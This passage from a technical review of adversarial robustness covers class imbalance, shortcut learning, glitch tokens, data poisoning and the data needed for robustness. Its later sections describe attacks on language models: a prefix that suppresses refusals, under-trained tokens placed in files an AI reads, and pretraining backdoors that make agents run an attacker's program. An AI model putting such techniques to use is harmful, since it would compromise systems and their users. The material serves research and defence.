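### Comparing the remedies

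Cho and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18, an imbalance ratio of 50 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures come from the point in training when each network did best against PGD.

| Method | All classes, clean | All classes, AutoAttack | Trucks, clean | Trucks, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.71% | 27.57% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| Balanced softmax | 68.43% | 32.27% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
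| RoBal | 70.54% | 28.83% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
| Balanced teacher | 70.81% | 34.32% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

The tail class's accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to 36.9% with the same 14,000 images, so its near-total collapse was avoidable. The long-tailed data left the network vulnerable, but how vulnerable depended on the training method. The 36.9% is probably somewhat too high because it was measured with PGD, and the same network's accuracy over all classes was 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack. RoBal's 33.1% is even more doubtful because its overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points between the two attacks.

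The results also depend heavily on when training stops. By the last epoch, accuracy on trucks had fallen from 22.0% to 8.7% for balanced softmax and from 33.1% to 15.9% for RoBal, while the balanced teacher's student still had 36.2%. Robust overfitting seems to affect the tail most, as one might expect with only 100 images to memorise. Even with the teacher, a larger network's accuracy on trucks dropped from 33.7% to 12.7% by the end of training.

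That comparison did not include class-specific budgets, but Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) tested them against balanced softmax, also at a ratio of 50, in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*. They used AutoAttack and counted the rarest eight classes as the tail, so their figures can't be compared with those for trucks alone.

| Method | All classes, AutoAttack | Rarest eight classes, AutoAttack |
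|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 28.90% | 15.48% |
| Class-specific budgets | 29.97% | 17.75% |
| Balanced softmax | 29.64% | 22.59% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 33.01% | 25.09% |

The three established methods are within about a point of each other overall but seven points apart on the tail, so overall and tail scores should be reported separately. Small differences mean little here, however, because Zhao and colleagues report a lower score for plain adversarial training under PGD (26.86%) than under AutoAttack. A single network can't produce both scores, so they must come from different runs or different points in training.

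Their own method combines balanced softmax with class-specific budgets. Every ten epochs, it also attacks part of the training set and records which wrong classes the model assigns to the attacked images. If the model mostly mistakes trucks for automobiles, the method pushes those two classes apart and leaves the boundary between trucks and frogs alone. In a version built on TRADES, removing this step lowered the tail's accuracy under PGD from 27.06% to 24.61%, though overall accuracy rose slightly. Removing balanced softmax, the simple correction for class size, did far more harm, lowering the tail's accuracy to 20.49%.

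None of these methods makes a model trained on long-tailed data as robust as one trained on balanced data. In tests by Dong and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 reached 48.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.32% for the balanced teacher. The full dataset also has more than three times as many images as the long-tailed version, so having less data probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

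### Equal numbers, unequal robustness

Balancing class sizes would not make all classes equally robust. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a network on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy differed little between classes, but robust accuracy was much lower for birds, cats and deer than for the other classes. When they plotted the network's internal representations, those three classes were more spread out under attack. Zhang and colleagues list several studies of such gaps in balanced datasets, including *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* by Xu and colleagues (2021).

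Adversarial training can make one class more vulnerable to attack even when the classes are the same size. Suppose two equally large classes differ on one measurement. One class is compact, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other is spread out, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier puts a single boundary between them, and the attacker can move the measurement by 0.5. If the boundary is set to minimize errors on clean data, the error rate under attack is about 25% for each class. Adversarial training moves the boundary towards the spread-out class. This lowers the error rate under attack to 11% for the compact class but raises it to 35% for the spread-out class, and the average falls from 25% to 23%.

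The boundary moves for a similar reason as in the example with unequal class sizes. The compact class is densely packed near the boundary, so a small shift away from it corrects more errors in that class than it adds in the other. Adversarial training lowers the average error by increasing errors in the class that is harder to defend, and example counts don't show which class that is. Balanced softmax wouldn't help either, because it is the same as the ordinary loss when the counts are equal.

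Results on long-tailed CIFAR-10 may depend on which class is rarest. The usual procedure shrinks the classes in a fixed order, so trucks are always the rarest. Trucks are not among the three classes that are hardest to defend in balanced data. If cats were the rarest class instead, the results might be worse and the remedies might help less.

### Rare attacks on a network

Intrusion detection is a more realistic test because researchers did not add the imbalance. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 1.2 million records of traffic between internet-connected devices. Port scans, which probe a machine for open connections, make up 35.8% of the records, and harmless traffic makes up 26.7%. One type of flood makes up 0.06%, and only about five records are examples of ARP spoofing.

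Raj and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees), and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD). The random forest had the best clean accuracy, 99.98%, but lost 73 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget, where the convolutional network still had 95.5% accuracy. In many of the tests, though, the models completely stopped detecting rare types of attack in the data that they had already struggled with, even though the researchers had repeated the rarer classes in the training data and given them more weight in the loss.

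Class size again explained only part of the vulnerability, since a rare class that looks very different from the others can be easy to defend. The F1 score, which combines how many attacks of a type a model catches with how often it is right when it reports one, fell by as much as 78% for the scanning and probing attacks. Those include port scans, the largest class, though the three types that were fragile in every model were smaller, with 3% to 6% of the records each. For password guessing, which makes up only 0.5% of the records, the score fell by just 0.04%.

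Robustness is also hardest to measure for the rarest classes. With a fifth of the data held back for testing, ARP spoofing has about one test example, which is too few to measure robustness. The attacks also changed the numbers that summarise each connection, such as its duration and packet counts, and an intruder may not be able to produce real traffic with exactly those values. Imbalance also helps intruders who can tamper with the training data. In the experiments in *RPP* (2026), planting a backdoor was easier in an imbalanced dataset than in a balanced one, even with the same share of poisoned examples.

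## How do misleading patterns in the data, accidental or planted, become openings?

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the intended task. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour gets almost every photograph right, but it fails on polar bears.

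Shortcuts and non-robust features overlap, but a shortcut can be robust and easy to see. No change of 8/255 per pixel turns a brown bear white, so fur colour is a shortcut that is robust to changes of that size. A test of robust accuracy at 8/255 would not reveal that a classifier depends on it. To exploit such a shortcut, an attacker makes a different kind of change, such as replacing the background of a photograph or adding a word to a sentence.

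### Why training prefers the simple pattern

Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. In a linear feature, one class has positive values and the other negative, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

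Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 complex "5-slab" features. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer matched the labels. They then scored how well the network still separated the classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shuffling all the complex features left the score at 1.0, while shuffling only the linear feature lowered it to 0.5. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when they removed the linear feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

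Suppose a network can separate two classes using either a linear feature or a banded one, which is 0 for every example of one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. Early in training, gradient descent changes a weight roughly according to how its input correlates with the label. All the examples push the weight on the linear feature in the same direction, but on the banded feature, the examples at −1 and +1 push in opposite directions and cancel out. Once the network fits the training set using the linear feature, the loss is close to zero, so the gradients are too small to change the other weights much. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights on the linear feature end up larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

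This preference, called simplicity bias, makes networks easier to attack. To fool a classifier that combined all 50 features, an attacker would have to change many of them at once, and the L2 size of the attack would grow with √d. A network that uses only one feature fails when that feature changes. Shah and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would fool a network on many inputs, and 99.6% of it fell on the linear feature. Networks with quite different designs relied on this same feature, so the same perturbation fooled them all. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks because the networks share a preference for simple patterns.

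In one experiment, every photograph of an automobile had a handwritten 0 above it, and every photograph of a truck had a handwritten 1. Four standard image networks trained on these images learned only the digits, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. An attacker could fool such a network by changing a few pixels of the digit.

Networks kept this preference even when it made them less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and the complex features always did, but networks still used the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Adversarial training helped somewhat when there were several simple features to combine, but the networks still ignored the complex ones.

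The features in these datasets are independent and differ sharply in complexity, which is rarely true of photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier evidence came from such partly artificial data, and proves the bias more generally, though only for networks with one hidden layer. The experiments show that simplicity bias can make a network fragile, but not how much of an ordinary network's fragility it causes. The bias can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that, even in balanced data, it can put one group of examples at a disadvantage if that group is more complex for the network than the others.

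### Words that give away the label

Text provides the clearest example of an accidental shortcut leading to a working attack. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for testing whether a model can follow simple inferences. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels, and they often did so in predictable ways. For example, someone asked to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" can just write "Nobody is playing a guitar". Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that particular words in the hypotheses predict the labels.

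Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, came to such words from the attacker's side. They looked for a short string of words, t_adv, that would push a model f towards a chosen wrong label ỹ on any input t:

$$\arg\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde y,\,f(t_{\text{adv}};t))\big]$$

The search starts with a filler word such as "the". It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement would lower this loss most over a batch of examples, swaps it in, and repeats.

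On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which had not been used to find the word, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

Wallace and colleagues then checked whether the attack words were the ones that gave away the labels. They ranked every word in the hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

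$$\text{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

This score is high when word w appears with label y more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and the other attack words also ranked high for the labels they produced. In a more convincing reverse test, Wallace and colleagues took the highest-ranking words for contradiction from the dataset, without consulting a model, and added them to entailment pairs. Accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "Nobody" and "no" arguably change a sentence's meaning, but "tv" does not. Anyone with the dataset could have found these attacks by counting words.

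The attack was much less effective on contradiction pairs, where the best words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and no fixed word can create that overlap in every pair.

Word counts explain less on SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Triggers made models return the attacker's chosen answer for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. But triggers assembled from words that often appear near the right kind of answer did little better than inserting the attacker's answer alone. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time on the model they were made for, which suggests that the model was mostly looking for a phrase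 of the right type.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Those experiments used small models, each trained for a single task. Large language models learn from far more varied text, but they may still pick up shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines sentence patterns, or sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography often follow one pattern, a model may learn to treat that pattern as a sign of the topic. The paper reports that one model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

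To test this, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, always came in its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern belonging to another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the right answer this often:

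| Wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites made no difference in the usual pattern, so the model relied little on the sentence's meaning. Smaller models showed similar drops. But the model failed on random words even in the usual pattern, so the Paris example overstates what a pattern can do alone. The design also favours the effect, because Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that two things are associated, to avoid giving away the subject. That left the pattern as one of the few clues to the kind of answer they wanted. The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not that they rely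 on it over meaning when the meaning is clear.

They also found drops in accuracy in finished models. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% in "in-domain" patterns to 36% in "cross-domain" ones. But they counted a pattern as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it had not. This definition creates part of the gap, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail with its synonyms. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset the patterns came from.

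In the security test, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40.0% of 1,000 harmful requests. When Shaib and colleagues put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request, the refusal rate fell to 2.5%. Those exercises contain no refusals, so the model may have learned that refusals don't follow text of that kind. When synonyms replaced the instruction's words but the sentence pattern stayed the same, the refusal rate was 35.7%, so the exact wording seems to have mattered much more than the pattern. Instructions from mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variations. A familiar phrase can therefore raise or lower a model's refusal rate, and sentence patterns explain only part of this effect.

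### Tokens that training hardly ever showed

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the text they later use to train the model, the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appear in the training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username.

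The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In most designs, training adjusts an input embedding only when its token appears in the text. The embedding of an unseen token therefore stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developer uses weight decay. An attacker can use the token to reach a part of the model that training never corrected, as with the always-zero inputs in the earlier linear example.

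Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens automatically by looking for unusually small input embeddings, or for output embeddings close to those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each candidate, and counted it as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Every model they tested had under-trained tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary.

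Two of the models Land and Bartolo tested share a tokenizer, which allows something close to a controlled test of the data's role. GPT-NeoX 20B trained on the same collection of text as the tokenizer and had 10 under-trained tokens among the 993 most suspicious. OLMo v1.7 7B trained on different text and had 178. The models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch between the tokenizer's text and OLMo's is the obvious explanation. Land and Bartolo also traced several long under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single document that repeated a very long variable name.

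Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o could not handle many of these tokens, and either invented other text or repeated themselves. One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared to make the model end its output. An attacker could put such tokens in a web page or file that an AI system will read. Land and Bartolo also warn that the tokens might help attackers get around a model's safeguards, but they did not test this, so they have stronger evidence that the tokens can disrupt a model than that attackers can use them to control it.

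Later work has improved the detection methods. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of suspicious tokens among the embeddings, GlitchProber looks for unusual activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model very uncertain about what comes next. *GlitchPatch* (2026) aims to repair the problem by changing how text is split into tokens, without changing the model's parameters.

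Safety training can leave a similar gap when it covers some languages much more thoroughly than others. A model may then comply with a request in one language that it would refuse in another.

### How a planted trigger becomes a feature

The patterns described so far got into the data by accident, but an attacker who can add to the training data can plant one on purpose. If the model learns from this data to respond to a trigger the attacker chose, that response is called a backdoor.

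Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to 250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, none of them airplanes, and labels all 250 "airplane". Within the training set, the square now predicts "airplane" perfectly. A network that ignored it would misclassify 0.5% of its training examples, so learning the square lowers the loss. Training also favours very simple features like the square. Learning it doesn't raise the loss on the other images, because none of them contains one. After training, the attacker can add a yellow square to any photograph and expect the network to label it "airplane".

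One rule fits all 250 examples here, whereas a network has to fit random wrong labels one by one. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal the rule, since those images do not contain the square.

This attack relies on wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice. But an attacker can also do damage while leaving every label correct.

### Poison that looks helpful

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, found a way to weaken adversarial training itself. Their attacker makes a small change p to each training image x so that it looks even more like its correct class y. To find the change, the attacker uses a separate network, f_craft, and solves

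$$\min_{\|p\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\text{craft}}(x+p),\,y\big)$$

Unlike an ordinary attack, which raises the loss, this one lowers it. Tao and colleagues call the result a hypocritical perturbation because it makes fragile features look more trustworthy than they are.

In a clean dataset like the earlier one with 900 weak features, the attack used during adversarial training, with a budget of 0.2, moves the weak features' average for class +1 from 0.1 to −0.1, so the model learns to ignore them.

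Now suppose the attacker has already shifted every feature in the training set by 0.2 towards the correct label, so the weak features average 0.3. The attack during training brings them back to 0.1, where they still point to the right class, and the model relies on them. Because the two changes cancel exactly, training produces the same fragile classifier as standard training on clean data. On real test inputs, where the weak features average 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse them as before.

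The effect depends on the direction of the planted change. Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training still produces the robust classifier if the attacker instead shifts the features away from the correct label by a moderate amount.

In the experiment, the attack changed every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255, and a ResNet-18 was then trained adversarially on those images with the same budget. The last row uses a larger training budget, but the test budget is 8/255 throughout.

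| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The poison lowered the network's robust accuracy by 11.55 points, while the model, the labels and the training method stayed the same. It also raised clean accuracy by almost six points, as one would expect if the network was relying more on fragile but predictive features. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the dataset had improved. The attacker made the poison with a ResNet-18, but it also worked on five other network designs.

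Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget repaired the damage. Tao and colleagues prove that doubling the budget from ε to 2ε is always enough in principle. The attacker has moved each training image by at most ε, and the test-time attack moves the original image by at most ε, so the two altered images are at most 2ε apart. Training against every change of up to 2ε to the poisoned image therefore covers every attack on the original. In practice, larger budgets lower accuracy on clean images, and finding a suitable one takes many training runs.

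The attack also needs control of most of the dataset. When every image was poisoned, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 37.61%, compared with 50.63% on clean data. It rose to 43.66% when a fifth of the images were clean and to 50.56% when four-fifths were. The attack is therefore no use to someone who can slip in only a few images. Tao and colleagues have in mind an organisation that publishes a dataset but does not want competitors to build robust models from it.

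### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Planting a backdoor in a language model takes far less poisoned text than earlier studies assumed. These models learn from enormous collections of public web text, to which almost anyone can add. The studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

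Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

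The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter ones, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smaller models.

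This makes sense if clean text does little to undo a backdoor. Ordinary text that never contains the trigger doesn't directly train the model to respond to it differently, so adding more of that text barely weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any weakening that does occur.

They found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack had similar success at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

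The study has limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies now sell. The planted behaviours were simple, and more complex ones might need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

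### Do planted triggers survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied that question with a more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

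One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in ordinary work on that company's computers. The figures are the share of test prompts for which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
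|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure. Even that lower rate may be enough, since an agent in daily use gives an attacker many tries.

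The poisoned training data clearly caused the behaviour in this case. In control tests, models trained without the poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability. Model size also had a large effect on how well the attack worked.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation, usually worked much better than sample conversations showing the behaviour. Hu and colleagues reason that later training changes how a model responds without correcting what it has learned about the world. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the agent's format. It began to work after the first round of clean fine-tuning, so a developer who tested for it only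 before then could have missed it.

These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. A rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens here, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 420,000. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried was equivalent to about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes produced the command. They trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as datasets grow.

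Clean training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents with a backdoor that at first worked every time. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut its success rate to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates had risen to 44% and 55%.

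## How far can more or better training data repair the weakness?

A dataset can have correct labels, balanced classes and clear examples and still be too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every attacked training image correctly. It classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. Its robustness did not extend to new images, a kind of failure that more data often fixes.

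### How many examples does robustness need?

Schmidt and colleagues prove that classes can be easy to tell apart and still require many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d values:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\theta^*,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$$

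Each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The curve is centred on the matching entry of θ* for one class and on minus that entry for the other. The learner does not know the entries of θ*, which are typically about 1 in size. The symbol c denotes a constant.

One labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. A linear classifier that uses yx from that single example as its weights has, with high probability, a clean error of at most 1%. For an L-infinity budget ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, averaging yx over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. No method can do much better. When σ is at the top of its range and θ* is random, any learning method that has fewer than about

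$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant, has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. With ε fixed, going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 196,608 of a 256×256 colour image multiplies √d by 8.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 input values, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. On a new input this noise largely cancels out, because it is unrelated to the noise in that input, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.25 moves each one against the sign of its weight, so the noise in the weights adds up, and accuracy falls to about half. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough to bring robust accuracy back above 99.9%. Averaging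 n examples divides the noise variance σ² by n, so it takes around σ² examples, or √d, to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

The lower limit holds for every method because a few examples give very little information about each entry of θ*. The best estimate of each entry is then close to zero, so the attacker can stay within the allowed change while subtracting the whole estimate from inputs of one class and adding it to inputs of the other. After that, the training examples no longer help to tell the classes apart. The same change defeats every classifier trained on those examples, which is another reason attacks might transfer.

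In the second model, the Bernoulli model, every input value is exactly +1 or −1. Each value matches the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy, but one example is enough for a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies the weights from that example. Its robust error is at most 1% for any ε below 1.

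Clean accuracy therefore does little to predict how much data robustness will need. Two distributions can be equally easy to learn on ordinary inputs, yet differ by a factor of √d in the data needed for robustness. The model matters too, since the Bernoulli distribution requires less data only when the classifier rounds its inputs. Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer at the front of the network greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These results fit Ding and colleagues' finding that pushing CIFAR-10's colours towards their extremes nearly doubled robust accuracy.

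The researchers also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Extra images without labels

Labelling half a million more photographs is expensive, but most of them may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether a prediction stays the same under attack, which doesn't require labels.

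Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that in the Gaussian model, the extra examples can all be unlabelled. The number of labels that gives reasonable clean accuracy is enough, and the total number of examples grows only by a constant factor. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the labelled images.
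2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Adversarially train a second network on both sets.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" used a classifier to select 500,000 relevant images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and excluded any close to a test image. Adding these images to the same kind of training raised robust accuracy under the paper's strongest gradient attack at 8/255 from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%.

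In one experiment on SVHN, a model trained on the 73,000 core images had a robust accuracy of 75.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 more images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that unlabelled data gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled examples.

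Carmon and colleagues still saw clear gains when only half of the extra images were relevant to the task. But returns diminished as they added more images, with the first 100,000 giving about half the gain of all 500,000.

### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, and many tasks have no such collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the extra photographs with artificial ones. They generated images with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, labelled them with a standard network, and adversarially trained on a mixture of real and generated images. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy reached 66.10%.

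*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% with half as many images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71% with 300 million generated images and a larger network.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the leaderboard's best known robust accuracy for six CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. All are wide residual networks, and the two numbers in each model's name give its depth and width.

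| Year | Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | None | 70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

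Larger networks and better training raised robust accuracy by 13 points between 2017 and 2020 without extra data. Training with generated images then added about another 13 points on a network of the same design and size, though the later models also trained for longer.

The 2024 record still stood in mid-2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it as first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is for a variant of the record-holding network with an extra operation added after training. RobustBench now lists the variant at 73.10%, below the original network, because an attack adapted to the extra operation lowered its score.

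### Why generated images help

Generated images help, which is odd because the generator was trained only on the original training set. Wang and colleagues separated some of the reasons by changing only the number of generated images in the pool, while keeping the network and the amount of training the same. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | At the best point in training | At the end |
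|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The network lost 9 points to robust overfitting when trained without generated images, but none when trained with 500,000 of them. Preventing this loss is only half of the benefit, and a developer could do that simply by stopping training early. Compared with the best early stop, a million generated images added another 9 points.

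The gain from 1 million to 50 million images was small partly because the training runs were too short to use most of the largest pool. Each run used only about 15 million generated images, counting repeats. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the training time did not help.

Generated images also help more when they resemble real ones. FID is a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, and lower is better. Wang and colleagues got 63.35% robust accuracy with a million images that had an FID of 1.82. When they stopped the generator before it had finished each image, the FID rose to 35.54 and a million images gave 57.78%. Even the poor images were better than none. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.93 points from extremely blurry images drawn from a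 bell curve fitted to each class.

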